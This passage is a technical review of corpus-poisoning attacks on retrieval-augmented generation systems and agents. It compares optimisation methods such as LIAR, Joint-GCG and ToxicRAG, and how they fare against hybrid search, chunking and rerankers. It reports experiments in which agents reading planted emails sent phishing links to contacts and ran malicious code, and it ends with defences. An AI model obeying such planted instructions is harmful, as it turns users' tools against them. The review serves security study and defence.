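When an attack optimises for the retriever and reader in separate stages, the later stage can undo the earlier one. The retriever embeds the whole passage, so adding or changing the reader string also changes the similarity score. If the first stage ends at 0.79 and the retrieval threshold is 0.77, the second stage can push the score below the threshold without affecting the loss it is minimising. Reversing the order can instead weaken the passage's effect on the reader. Zou and colleagues wrote the false text first,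 and the search for a retrieval string may then have made that text slightly less convincing.

*Phantom* reports one retrieval failure rate per trigger, with or without a reader string, so it doesn't measure how much the second stage reduces retrieval. Its success rates do put an upper limit on the reduction. With the trigger "amazon" and the reader Vicuna-7B, the complete passage produced a hostile answer for 67 of 75 test queries, and the unattacked system never produced one. The retriever must have returned the complete passage at least 67 times, so the second stage can't have prevented more than eight retrievals. For "xbox", the limit is nine. The reader string was much shorter than the retriever string in these tests, which probably limited the reduction.

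The second stage was often worth that risk. With Vicuna-7B, it raised the share of hostile answers from 57% to 89% for "amazon" and from 17% to 81% for "lebron james". With Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B as readers, the command was enough without a reader string.

### Taking turns

The attack that Zhao and colleagues built after their warm-up experiment failed is called LIAR. It goes back and forth between the two parts instead of optimising each only once. With $R$ for the retriever string, $T$ for a fixed instruction and $G$ for the reader string, they state the aim as a bi-level problem, in which one optimisation contains another:

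$$\min_{G}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{reader}}\big(R^*(G) \oplus T \oplus G\big) \quad \text{where} \quad R^*(G) = \arg\max_{R}\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{d \in \mathcal{D}} s(d,\; R \oplus T \oplus G)$$

Passages $d$ from the corpus stand in for the users' questions. The important part is $R^*(G)$, which means that whenever the reader string changes, the retriever string should change to suit it.

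LIAR updates $R$ for several steps with $G$ fixed, then $G$ for several steps with $R$ fixed, and repeats. If a change to $G$ lowers the similarity, the next updates to $R$ can raise it again. But each round ends with updates to $G$, so the last changes to the finished passage do not account for retrieval.

Unlike the weighted sum, the bi-level problem has an outer loss that measures only the effect on the reader, so minimising it can favour a very persuasive reader string over a slightly less persuasive one that would succeed more often overall. LIAR optimises retrieval for each reader string as well as it can, but it doesn't penalise strings that are hard to retrieve.

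Zhao and colleagues offer a proof and an experiment as evidence that LIAR converges. The proof relies on the retrieval objective being linear in the passage's embedding, and therefore convex. However, LIAR searches by swapping tokens, and the embedding isn't a linear function of the tokens, so the proof doesn't show that this search converges. The experiment is more convincing. The retrieval rate reached about 80% in the first fifth of training and stayed there, while the share of answers that met the attacker's goal rose more slowly to about 60%.

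Adding the retriever string seems to make the attack only slightly less effective against the reader. LIAR's success rate divided by its retrieval rate is about 88% on both Natural Questions and MS MARCO, roughly five points below the rate at which the version without a retriever string misled the reader.

### Both losses in every update

Wang and colleagues designed Joint-GCG to use both losses at every step. It builds on GCG, which at each step uses the gradient to list promising token swaps, then computes the actual loss for a batch of them and keeps the best.

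Retrieval is easy to add to the second part. The attacker writes out each candidate passage, computes its similarity to the question, and includes that similarity in the loss. Adding retrieval to the first part is harder. The reader's gradient is a table with a row for each token position and a column for each token in its vocabulary. The retriever has a different vocabulary and splits the text differently, so the rows and columns of its table don't match the reader's, and the attacker can't simply add the two tables.

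Joint-GCG deals with the columns by learning to translate between the vocabularies. It uses the many tokens that appear in both to train a small neural network that converts the reader's token vectors into the retriever's. It then approximates each retriever token as a weighted mixture of reader tokens. If the retriever's "river" were best approximated by 0.7 of the reader's "river" and 0.3 of its "stream", those weights would determine how much of the retriever's gradient for "river" went to each reader token.

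To test the network, Wang and colleagues held back some of the shared tokens. For 98% of these, the converted vector was closer to the matching retriever token than to any other. Linear regression, a much simpler method, did almost as well at 95%. The test doesn't measure how well the translation works for tokens that only one model has, which are the ones that need it most.

The rows must be aligned because the two models may split the same word in different places. Joint-GCG assigns each retriever token's gradient to the characters in that token, then averages over the characters in each reader token. If the retriever splits "Danube" into "dan" and "ube" while the reader keeps it whole, the reader's token gets half of its retriever gradient from each piece. After both conversions, the tables have the same shape, and Joint-GCG adds them, weighting the retriever's by α and the reader's by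 1 − α.

### Does the weight move in the right direction?

Joint-GCG recalculates α as the search proceeds. It measures the planted passage's lead over the best clean passage, in units of the average gap between neighbouring scores in the top-k:

$$D = \frac{s(q,p) - s_{(1)}(q)}{\text{average gap}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-D}}$$

The passage only has to beat the k-th clean score to be retrieved, so D can be negative even when the reader receives the passage. Wang and colleagues aim for first place because they found that attacks succeed more often when the passage ranks higher, and because a lead gives the passage room to lose some similarity later.

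They say that the weight adjusts to prevent retrieval from degrading. The printed formula does the opposite. Take k = 3 and clean scores of 0.82, 0.79 and 0.77, which have an average gap of 0.025:

| Planted passage's score | Position | D | Weight on retrieval (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | First | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| 0.78 | Third | −1.6 | 0.17 |
| 0.74 | Not retrieved | −3.2 | 0.04 |

The formula puts most of the weight on retrieval when the passage already ranks first, and almost none when the passage has dropped out of the top-k. Changing the sign of D would make the formula match the text.

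The printed formula may contain a sign error that isn't in the code. Wang and colleagues report that the adaptive weight did at least as well as every fixed weight they tried, which would be surprising if it stopped helping passages just when they were no longer being retrieved. Alternatively, the exact weight may not matter much, which would fit how little some of the method's other parts contribute.

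### More retrieval, not more persuasion

Wang and colleagues compared Joint-GCG with LIAR and with GCG applied only to the reader. They adapted LIAR to produce false answers to known questions instead of harmful answers to unknown ones. Each attack planted one passage per question for 100 questions from each of three question sets. Each passage consisted of a string for the attack to optimise, followed by the question and a falsehood.

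The largest differences on Natural Questions appeared with the further-trained Contriever as the retriever. These are the results with Llama-3-8B as the reader:

| Attack | Retrieved | Success | Success ÷ retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG on the reader only | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| LIAR | 93% | 89% | 95% |
| Joint-GCG | 99% | 92% | 93% |

The last column estimates how often the attack succeeded when the retriever returned the passage. The estimate is slightly too high if the reader sometimes gave the target answer without the passage. Joint-GCG's 20-point advantage over reader-only optimisation comes entirely from retrieval, since its estimated success rate after retrieval is lower.

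That lower rate may reflect harder questions rather than less persuasive passages. Joint-GCG's passages were retrieved for 27 more questions in every 100, and the clean passages for those questions may have contradicted the falsehood better. If Joint-GCG also succeeded on all 72 questions for which the reader-only passages were retrieved, it succeeded on 20 of the other 27, or about 74%.

Without any optimisation, the success rate was 50%. Optimising for the reader alone made the falsehoods persuasive enough to mislead the reader almost every time it received the passage, so a joint method could improve little except retrieval.

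Retrieval was 72% after the reader-only search, but the paper gives no rate for Natural Questions before optimisation, so it is unclear whether the search lowered it. A fall is plausible, because Zou and colleagues found that similar passages were retrieved at least 89% of the time with each of three retrievers. However, their passages did not have an extra string in front of the question, and that string could have lowered the similarity even before the search changed it.

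For MS MARCO, the paper does give both figures. With Llama-3-8B as the reader, the reader-only search changed the retrieval rate only slightly, from 98% to 96% with Contriever and from 70% to 74% with BGE, another retriever. So ignoring the retriever doesn't always make retrieval worse, perhaps because words that make the target answer more likely also bring the passage closer to the question.

Changing the retriever almost removed the advantage on Natural Questions too. With Llama-3-8B as the reader, BGE retrieved the reader-only passages for 96% of questions, and reader-only GCG and Joint-GCG both succeeded 93% of the time. LIAR achieved perfect retrieval but only 89% success. It used half its steps and half its string on retrieval, which was already nearly solved, and so had less of both for the reader. On HotpotQA with BGE, reader-only GCG also succeeded more often than LIAR, at 98% against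 94%.

The paper's claimed improvement of up to 25 percentage points comes from settings where reader-only passages were retrieved only 72% to 73% of the time. Across all 12 combinations of retriever, reader and question set, Joint-GCG beat the better of the two competing methods by an average of 2.4 points, and it tied in three of them.

Some of Joint-GCG's lead over LIAR also came from how the experiment counted steps. LIAR splits its steps between retriever and reader, so with the same total it makes half as many reader updates as Joint-GCG. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues ran LIAR for twice as long with Contriever. LIAR's average success rate was then 94.8%, against 95.5% for Joint-GCG, and on Natural Questions with Llama-3-8B LIAR was ahead, 94% to 92%. Wang and colleagues nevertheless write that Joint-GCG consistently outperformed the longer LIAR runs.

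The comparison with Phantom is even less certain. Joint-GCG finished ahead by two queries out of 25 for each of three triggers, in a single run, and both attacks started from a string already optimised for the retriever. For "iphone", Joint-GCG soon turned all three initial failures into successes, but its total rose only from 22 to 23, so it must have stopped working on two queries where it had succeeded. When one passage has to serve many queries, lowering the average loss can still make the passage fail on some of them.

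### How much of the method is needed?

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of Joint-GCG to see what each contributed. In one version, the gradient came only from the reader, but similarity apparently still counted in the choice between candidate swaps. In another, the retriever helped to propose swaps, but only the reader's loss decided between them. On Natural Questions with Contriever, the success rates were:

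| Where retrieval enters the search | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (reader-only GCG) | 72% | 70% |
| Choosing between swaps | 91% | 93% |
| Proposing swaps | 87% | 94% |
| Both (Joint-GCG) | 92% | 95% |

Including retrieval in either part of the step recovers most of the difference. With Llama-3-8B, using retrieval only to choose between swaps recovers 19 of the 20 percentage points. The vocabulary translation and aligned gradients add the last point. The paper reports that they add an average of 2 points across all six combinations of question set and reader, but its own figures give about 1.

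A badly aligned retriever gradient can lower an attack's success rate. Wang and colleagues tried a simpler alternative to full alignment, passing translated reader tokens through the retriever without splitting the text the way the retriever normally would. With Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions, its success rate was 81%, 10 points lower than with no retriever gradient. Full alignment avoids that loss but barely improves on leaving the retriever gradient out.

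An attacker needs the retriever's parameters to propose swaps, but can choose between them using only similarity scores, which anyone who can query the embedding model can compute. In these tests, an attacker with only those scores would have done almost as well as one with the retriever's parameters, although they would still have needed the reader's parameters to optimise the reader's half of the objective.

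### When the attacker can't see the competition

Joint-GCG also assumes that the attacker can see which clean passages the system retrieves for the target question. The search uses them to measure the planted passage's lead and to test whether the reader still gives the target answer when they are in the context. Wang and colleagues argue that this is realistic because many systems cite their sources. To see what happens without this access, they had GPT-4o-mini write ten passages on each question and optimised against those instead. They then tested the planted passages against the real MS MARCO corpus:

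| Retriever and reader | Success before optimisation | Optimised against synthetic passages | Optimised against real passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, Llama-3-8B | 51% | 62% | 94% |
| Contriever, Qwen2-7B | 49% | 58% | 96% |
| BGE, Llama-3-8B | 31% | 41% | 87% |
| BGE, Qwen2-7B | 27% | 37% | 92% |

Optimising against synthetic passages achieved only 15% to 26% of the improvement possible with real ones, though the paper still calls the resulting success rates commendable.

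With Contriever, the attack failed more often because the reader relied on the clean passages, which the search had not optimised the strings against. Retrieval didn't cause the extra failures, since the planted passages were retrieved for every question in both versions. The strings evidently work best in the context they were optimised for.

With BGE, the gains in retrieval held up better than the gains in persuasion. For Llama-3-8B, synthetic optimisation raised retrieval from 70% to 89%. Success divided by retrieval rose only from 44% to 46%, so nearly all the improvement came from retrieval. A passage's similarity to the question doesn't depend on the other passages, which may explain why an attacker can improve that similarity without seeing the other passages.

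Wang and colleagues also tested whether passages optimised for one retriever worked on another, and describe the transfer as strong. With Llama-3-8B as the reader, Contriever retrieved the BGE-optimised passages for 96% of MS MARCO questions, but it retrieved the unoptimised passages for 98%, so optimisation had not helped. BGE retrieved the Contriever-optimised passages for 87% of questions, up from 70% for the unoptimised passages.

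The benefit also shrank when the reader changed. With BGE, passages optimised on Qwen2-7B succeeded 41% of the time on Llama-3-8B, compared with 31% without optimisation and 87% when optimised on Llama-3-8B itself. Optimising on Llama-3-8B raised success on Qwen2-7B from 27% to 41%. These gains are useful to an attacker who doesn't know the reader, but they are small compared with the paper's main results.

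### Natural text in place of a joint search

ToxicRAG, Lu and colleagues' attack, is designed to meet both conditions without gradients. For each question, a language model writes one document, framed as a report that knowledge has changed. The document states the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and attributes the attacker's answer to several institutions. Like CorruptRAG's passages, the document stays on the question's subject while discrediting the clean passages.

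Lu and colleagues require that the document be retrieved and that it produce the target answer, but their procedure checks only the answer. A stand-in language model receives the question and the candidate document, and if its answer doesn't contain the target, the attack model revises the document. A revision could make the document harder to retrieve without the procedure detecting it, much as the second stage of Phantom could. The risk seems small in practice, because changing the maximum number of revisions from zero to four made little difference to success.

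With four small readers of 4 to 8 billion parameters, ToxicRAG succeeded 86% to 91% of the time on Natural Questions, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA and 61% to 63% on MS MARCO. Zou and colleagues' simpler passage, which is the question followed by a falsehood, succeeded 22% to 46% of the time across the same tests. But on Natural Questions, a planted passage of this kind ranked first in retrieval for 90% of questions, compared with 47% for ToxicRAG. Once both reached the top five, the content of the document mattered more than its rank.

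This result depends on the planted documents having few clean passages to compete with. The HotpotQA index held only 200 clean passages and the Natural Questions index even fewer, so nearly every question retrieved some planted document. The MS MARCO index held 9,139 clean passages, and there a planted document reached the top five for only 66% of questions with ToxicRAG, compared with 88% with the simpler passage. These figures count any planted document, not just the one written for the question.

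ToxicRAG's success rate of 61% to 63% on MS MARCO is close to its 66% retrieval rate, so it must have misled the reader nearly every time its documents were retrieved. More persuasive documents could have raised the success rate only slightly. If the documents had been retrieved as often as the simpler passages and had stayed as convincing, the success rate would have been around 83%. A check on retrieval during revision could therefore have helped most on MS MARCO, but Lu and colleagues didn't try one.

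The exact success rates are less reliable than the contrast between retrieval and persuasion. ToxicRAG's success rate was 0 to 11 percentage points higher than that of the best rival attack, depending on the question set and reader. But its success rate with Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions was 88% in the main test and 71% in a later comparison of retrievers that apparently used the same settings. The rate also fell from 80% to 70% on HotpotQA and from 62% to 56% on MS MARCO. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that different attacks may have been tested on different samples of questions. Differences this large between two runs of the same attack could account for most of ToxicRAG's lead.

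## Do these results carry over to realistic systems?

Most of the attacks described so far were tested on a simple system in which a single retriever ranked short passages by vector similarity, the question was worded as the attacker expected, and the reader received the top five passages. Real systems often add keyword search, split long documents into pieces, re-score the results with a second model, or let an agent decide what to search for. Each of these features changes either the planted passage's score or the score it has to beat. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their attack against hybrid search or reranking, but other researchers have tested similar attacks in such systems.

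### Keyword and hybrid search

Hybrid search combines vector similarity with a keyword method such as BM25. One way to combine them is a weighted average. With $\hat v$ for the vector score and $\hat b$ for the BM25 score, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each question, and $w$ for the weight on vector search,

$$\text{score}(q,p) = w\,\hat v(q,p) + (1-w)\,\hat b(q,p)$$

Suppose a planted passage has the best vector score (1.0) but a keyword score of 0.0 because it shares no useful words with the question, while a clean passage scores 0.8 on vector search and 0.6 on keywords. With equal weights on the two scores, the clean passage wins by 0.70 to 0.50. With 70% of the weight on vector search, it still wins by 0.74 to 0.70.

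Reciprocal rank fusion, another common method, ignores the scores and uses only each passage's position in the two lists:

$$\text{score}(q,p) = \sum_{\text{lists}} \frac{1}{60 + \text{rank}}$$

A planted passage that ranks first by vector similarity but doesn't appear in the keyword list scores 1/61. Any clean passage that ranks 61st or better in both lists scores higher, so the planted passage will usually miss the top ten.

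Hybrid search is a serious obstacle for text optimised only for an embedding model. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested 50 attacks on a collection of 67,941 documents from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. Each attack planted two documents, one mostly harmless and one containing malicious instructions. A pair counted as retrieved only if both documents reached the top five results. Vector search alone retrieved 19 of the 50 pairs, while hybrid search retrieved none at any of the three weights tested.

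Zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The test is also harder for the attacker than most, because the attack needs both documents. With vector search, at least one of the two reached the top five in 36 of the 50 attacks, so an attack that needs only one might also do better against hybrid search.

Thornton then optimised both documents for word overlap as well as vector similarity, and both were retrieved in 20% to 44% of 25 trials, depending on the weight. But these trials used a sample of only 2,000 documents, so some of the recovery may have come from having fewer competing documents.

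Hybrid search made no difference on a 2,000-document sample of Wikipedia. All 25 pairs reached the top five with or without keyword search, probably because Wikipedia has few passages about bypassing a company's login system. Thornton still reports a 0% success rate on Wikipedia because the documents also appeared in the results for harmless questions, which counted as failure.

Hybrid search retrieves planted text much more readily when the text copies the question, since it then matches the question's words as well as its meaning. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, planted passages made of the full question followed by an unrelated instruction. They used 300 scientific claims from SciFact and 323 queries from the medical collection NFCorpus, and combined BM25 with a vector method by reciprocal rank fusion.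 A single planted passage reached the top ten for 100% of the SciFact queries and 89% of the NFCorpus queries. Planting five passages per query raised the NFCorpus rate only to 91%.

The NFCorpus rate is probably lower because its queries are short. Not counting common words, they average about two and a half words, which make up only a small part of a passage that also contains a long instruction.

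The vector method was latent semantic analysis, an old technique that builds vectors based on which words occur together, so the hybrid's two halves were more alike than they would be in a modern system. Sung and colleagues also tested a small neural embedding model, BGE-small, by itself. It returned at least one of the five planted passages for every SciFact query and 98.8% of the NFCorpus queries. A hybrid of BM25 and BGE-small would presumably return the planted passages about as often, because both halves would rank them highly.

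Hybrid search may therefore reverse the advantage that optimised fragments had over repeated questions in the tests of Chang and colleagues. Their optimisation method favours any token that raises vector similarity, whether or not it appears in the question, so a fragment that works on vector search alone could fail in a hybrid system where copying the question still works. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods on a hybrid system with a modern embedding model.

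### Chunks and rerankers

When a system splits a planted document into chunks $c_1, \dots, c_n$, the retriever scores each chunk separately. The retrieval condition becomes

$$\max_i \; s(q,c_i) > s_{(k)}(q)$$

and the chunk that gets in must also contain the false claim. If the document opens with the question and makes its claim three paragraphs later, the retriever may return the opening without the claim.

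*Rag 'n Roll* (De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino, 2024) measured this in a question-answering system built with LangChain, a popular toolkit for RAG applications. The test used 119 questions, each with one genuine document and one malicious one, plus 3,000 unrelated documents. By default, the system cut documents into chunks of up to 1,000 characters and gave six of them to Llama-3-8B. Before the attack, the system answered 75% of the questions correctly.

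A malicious document with no text added to aid retrieval produced the false answer for 19% of questions and a mixture of the false and correct answers for another 18%. Adding the question at the start of the document raised the rate of purely false answers only to 24%, but adding it directly before the false claim raised the rate to 39%. Averaged over all the attacks tested, moving the added text from the start to just before the claim raised the rate from 18% to 27%. De Stefano and colleagues say this move typically doubles the rate, which is true of some of the attacks but not of the average.

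Chunk size hardly mattered between 400 and 1,800 characters. Two of the three rerankers also left the results about the same. A reranker reads the question and a candidate passage together and gives the pair a new score, which is slower than comparing two vectors but usually more accurate. The third reranker, from the BGE family, reduced the attacks' success but also halved the share of correct answers on the clean corpus, so it was probably not working properly in that set-up.

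Results from 2026 look very different. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested attacks on three question sets with six readers, first without chunking or reranking and then with both. They also built an attack of their own for the longer pipeline. The ranges cover all 18 combinations of question set and reader:

| Attack | Success with retrieval only | Success with chunking and reranking |
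|---|---|---|
| Question followed by a falsehood | 84–93% | 12–17% |
| Joint-GCG | 88–96% | 27–37% |
| Attack built for chunking and reranking | 90–96% | 89–96% |

The new attack adds terms to the joint objective. It rewards a passage for its reranker score as well as its similarity to the question, computes both for chunks of several sizes, and penalises text whose similarity changes when the chunk boundaries move. It starts from a passage that a language model has written to make sense on its own and answer the question directly. Against GPT-4o on Natural Questions, the success rate was 14% when Nie and colleagues optimised for retrieval alone and 92% when they used all the terms.

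One of the six readers, DeepSeek-R1, is a reasoning model. It gave the new attack's target answer for 91% to 96% of questions, so reasoning did not help it much here.

The collapse of the older attacks is harder to believe. Nie and colleagues explain it by fragmentation, and measure how much of a document's similarity to the question survives in its best chunk:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\max_i \, s(q,c_i)}{s(q,D)}$$

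Here $D$ is the whole planted document. With 128-character chunks, they report a median retention of 0.32 for passages that open with the question. But a typical Natural Questions query of nine words fits easily into 128 characters, so the first chunk would be mostly the question. That chunk should be at least as similar to the question as the whole passage is, giving a retention of about 1 or more. A passage of the original kind, a question followed by a short falsehood, would also often fit whole into a 512-character chunk, the largest size they used. Perhaps they placed the older attacks inside longer documents, but they do not mention this in their description of the experiment.

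The comparison also added chunking and reranking together, so it's unclear which of them stopped the older attacks. Clean accuracy hardly changed in these tests, even though one of the two rerankers was BGE-reranker-base, which halved accuracy for De Stefano and colleagues. The two teams clearly used it in different ways.

Splitting documents into chunks probably hurts a planted document if its retrieval text and its claim end up in different chunks, though an attacker can probably avoid this in most cases by writing short, self-contained passages. Rerankers should penalize strings of unrelated tokens, but they are probably less likely to reject a fluent falsehood that answers the question, since it resembles the passages they are designed to rank highly. Experiments have not yet established how large either effect is in a typical system.

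De Stefano and colleagues found that the other documents in the collection had a larger effect. In a smaller test with 20 questions, six malicious documents succeeded about 60% of the time against one genuine document with the answer, but adding more genuine documents lowered the rate, to about 45% with four. They conclude that changing the system's settings does little to stop attacks, but this depends partly on whether mixed answers count as successes. With their best settings, the attack that copied the question produced purely false answers for 32% of questions, down from 39%. When mixed answers are included, the rate fell from 58% to 36%. Those settings included a stronger reader, GPT-4, and twice as many chunks, and either could account for the improvement.

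### Unknown models and unexpected wording

An attacker outside the organisation may not know which embedding model it uses, and fragments tuned to one model often fail on another. Thornton reports that, in a security vendor's collection of 156,777 documents, malicious documents optimised for other collections were never retrieved, while those optimised with the vendor's own embedding model always ranked first or second. The comparison covered only three scenarios, and the unsuccessful documents were written for different collections as well as a different model, so their failure could have come from the subject matter as much as from the embeddings.

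The attacker also has to guess how people will phrase their questions. Sung and colleagues tested how much of a query's wording a planted passage needs to be retrieved, using 162 of the longer SciFact claims as queries. When each of the five planted passages contained only two randomly chosen words from the claim, about a fifth of its meaningful words, hybrid search returned at least one of the passages for 39.5% of claims. With four words, about two fifths of the meaningful words, the rate was 89.5%.

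Those words still came from the exact claim, so the test shows what happens when the attacker knows part of the wording and is less informative about users who choose entirely different words. The experiments of De Stefano and colleagues come closer to that situation. GPT-4 reworded every question before the system received it, while the attacks presumably used the original. An average of 2.6 of the six retrieved chunks came from the malicious document when the original question was placed next to the false claim, compared with 1.9 when the document had no added text. The added question evidently still helped after the rewording.

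Optimised fragments are also usually retrieved when the user's question is worded somewhat differently. Chang and colleagues found that paraphrasing the question lowered retrieval by less than 10% on most of their collections. This is to be expected, since a paraphrase keeps the meaning. A question that asks for something slightly different could still fail to retrieve the fragment.

### Agents that write their own queries

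An AI agent often writes its own search queries based on the user's request, so an attacker who has guessed the request exactly may still not know what the retriever will receive. Zou and colleagues tested their attack on a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and actions such as searching. The attack succeeded for 72%, 58% and 52% of questions on their three question sets, compared with 91% to 99% for the black-box attack on the ordinary pipeline. These rates do not show whether the agent's searches missed the planted passages or the agent retrieved them and rejected them.

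In their Enron email tests, Chang and colleagues measured the two steps separately and planted one malicious email for each of the ten questions. Besides searching the mailbox, the agent could look up contacts, send messages and run Python code. When the email began with the user's question, retrieval fell short in only one of the five attacks, the one that tried to spread a phishing link along with instructions to copy the attack. GPT-4o retrieved that email in 56% of runs and GPT-4o-mini in 63%.

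Chang and colleagues blame the agents' habit of rewriting the user's question, sometimes into something quite different, but that can't be the full explanation because agents presumably rewrote questions in the other attacks too. The phishing email differed in being less similar to the query, at 0.70 on average, compared with 0.73 to 0.78 for the others. The text after the question was evidently further from the subject, which left less margin for changes in the question's wording. Sending the original questions straight to the retriever would show how much the rewriting contributed, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

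Optimised fragments solved the retrieval problem in this mailbox. With a ten-token fragment, the agents retrieved the malicious email in at least 98% of runs for every attack. What happened next varied enormously:

| Attacker's goal | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed answer | 2% | 0% |
| Send a phishing link | 66% | 64% |
| Send a copy of the attack's instructions | 0% | 46% |
| Send a phishing link to every contact | 92% | 58% |
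| Run malicious code | 4% | 26% |
| Run malicious code, with several agents | 72% | 42% |

GPT-4o seems to have treated sending emails as ordinary work but avoided openly suspicious steps, such as running an unexplained script. It ran the script much more often when the system had several agents. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent that runs the script receives it from another agent and never sees the original email, so it has no reason to be suspicious. They did not test this explanation.

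Each rate comes from 50 runs, so the difference between 2% and 92% is far too large to be chance, but smaller differences could be. Another mailbox might also contain more emails that compete with the planted one. Still, the result shows that retrieval can be almost certain while the attack's success rate ranges from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the attacker's goal.

Both models date from 2024. Thornton tested newer models by placing malicious documents directly in the context of five of them and checking whether their answers repeated usable attack instructions. GPT-5.3 repeated them in 7 of 15 scenarios and Llama 4 in 14. The newer models were still vulnerable to such documents once they received them, though 15 scenarios are too few to rank the models reliably.

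### Adding text to a page that search already returns

An attacker can avoid most of the ranking problem by adding text to a page that already ranks well, because the new text appears in the results along with the page. Almost anyone can add text to sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied this route at Cornell Tech. Deep-research agents break a question into many web searches and write a report from the results. One might expect so many searches to protect against any single bad source. But Zhang and colleagues found that the same user-written pages kept turning up. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three openly available agents, and measured how often a page $u$ came back for the set of questions $Q$ on one topic:

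$$\text{recurrence}(u) = \frac{\text{number of questions in } Q \text{ for which the agent fetched } u}{|Q|}$$

One agent, OmniThink, retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products. How often pages recurred across questions varied by topic. Another agent, STORM, retrieved 48 recurring user-written pages about cancelling an internet service, but only one about weight-loss supplements, where official health sites probably filled the results.

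For the attack, Zhang and colleagues picked the most frequently retrieved user-written page for each agent and topic. Whenever the search returned that page, their software added about 13 words promoting an invented product or service to the short excerpt the agent received. They published nothing on the live web. The results for a single altered page were:

| Agent | Search returned the page | Report named the product | Named when the page was returned |
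|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 22% | 38% |

No report named the product unless the search had returned the altered page, so the second column is the first multiplied by the third. The reports named the product in 22% to 37% of all runs. The abstract states that the reports cited the attacker's content in 38% to 51% of cases, but those are the rates in the third column, which counts only runs where the search returned the page.

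The first column measures how often the agents' searches returned the original page, not whether they would return the attacker's text. A real comment would have to survive moderation and get into the search engine's index, and the engine would have to include those 13 words in an excerpt of about 25. The edit could also change the page's rank. The experiment assumed that all of these outcomes favored the attacker.

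The choice of page may also have made the attack easier. Zhang and colleagues selected each page from records of the agent's searches on the topic. An attacker can collect such records for an open system by running it, but with a commercial service the attacker usually sees only the sources cited in the final report.

The attack still worked when the agents received whole Reddit threads instead of excerpts. The threads were typically about 1,000 words long, with about 130 words added at the end. The attack altered up to three pages per topic, and when an agent retrieved one of them, its report named the product 30% to 53% of the time. OmniThink was the most resistant, probably because it splits pages into chunks and keeps only those closest to the subject of each section, so the added text had to pass a second retrieval test. In a company's RAG system that indexes chunks, a new comment at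 the bottom of a popular page could likewise become a separate chunk, and would then have to beat the entry threshold on its own text alone.

Commercial agents differ in how often they cite user-written pages, which made up 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 3 of 748 in OpenAI's Deep Research. An agent can read a page without citing it, so the OpenAI figure does not rule out exposure. Zhang and colleagues did not attack either service because that would have meant posting false information on public sites.

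People appear to be trying this already. After an early version of the paper became public, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements reported posts that seemed intended to influence AI answers, and some changed their rules. Zhang and colleagues then simulated an attack promoting a nonexistent supplement, using 460 questions adapted from such communities. Co-STORM received the altered text for 99 questions and named the supplement in 46 reports (10% of the total). The simulation shows what could happen if a post reached the search excerpt, but neither it nor the moderators' accounts establish that a real post has changed an agent's answer.

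## Can defenders make use of the retrieval requirement?

A planted passage needs text that lifts it above the entry threshold. A defender can try to disrupt or detect that text, or to outrank the passage. How well this works depends on what the attacker planted. An off-topic instruction needs an added fragment to be retrieved, so neutralising the fragment stops the attack, but an on-topic falsehood contains no extra text to remove.

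### Disrupting the match

An attacker usually prepares a passage for one wording of a question, so an operator can have a language model reword each question before searching. Zou and colleagues tested this in 2024 with five GPT-4 paraphrases of each target question. Their black-box passages, which open with the original wording, did slightly worse:

| Question set | Success, original wording | Success, paraphrased | F1, original wording | F1, paraphrased |
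|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| HotpotQA | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MS MARCO | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

On HotpotQA, the retriever returned essentially all the planted passages either way, so the small drop in attack success must have another cause. Perhaps the reader model is less likely to repeat a falsehood when the question copied above it no longer matches the user's.

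Paraphrasing also did little to reduce retrieval of Chang and colleagues' optimised fragments, and when the attacker prepared for it, retrieval returned to its original level or sometimes higher. Paraphrasing also requires an extra model call and can change the question. In one of their examples, a question about tax on "the money" became one about tax on "the money transferred".

The defender can alter the passages instead. Chang and colleagues found that masking random tokens had a negligible effect, because a fragment often still works after losing some of its tokens. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, propose a more selective version. RAGMask retrieves more passages than the reader needs, hides a few neighbouring tokens at a time, and measures how much the similarity to the question falls. Write $p_{-j}$ for the passage with its j-th segment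 hidden and δ for the tolerance. RAGMask deletes the segment if

$$s(q,p) - s(q,p_{-j}) \ge \delta$$

It then ranks the edited passages again. A passage that owed its place to one short fragment should drop out of the top-k.

RAGPart, the other method in the paper, prepares the corpus in advance. In its main configuration, it cuts each document into five fragments, embeds them separately, and averages the vectors of every group of three. This produces ten vectors per document and ten versions of the index. The system searches all ten and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results.

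Averaging dilutes text that the attacker has concentrated in one fragment. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that a group favours the attacker only if at least two of its three fragments contain such text. If $h$ of the five fragments contain it, the number of compromised groups is

$$\binom{5}{3} - \binom{5-h}{3} - h\binom{5-h}{2}$$

This gives 3 of the 10 groups for h = 2 and 7 for h = 3, so the clean groups are a majority with two affected fragments but not with three. When the system returns several documents, a clean majority doesn't guarantee safety, because a planted document can still appear often enough to take one of the lower places.

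To test both methods, Pathmanathan and colleagues took irrelevant documents and added text to get them retrieved. The table gives the share of Natural Questions queries for which the retriever returned at least one relevant document without an attack, and at least one planted document when the attacker had added the question to it:

| Retriever | Relevant: no defence | RAGPart | RAGMask | Planted: no defence | RAGPart | RAGMask |
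|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78% | 54% | 69% | 78% | 3% | 4% |
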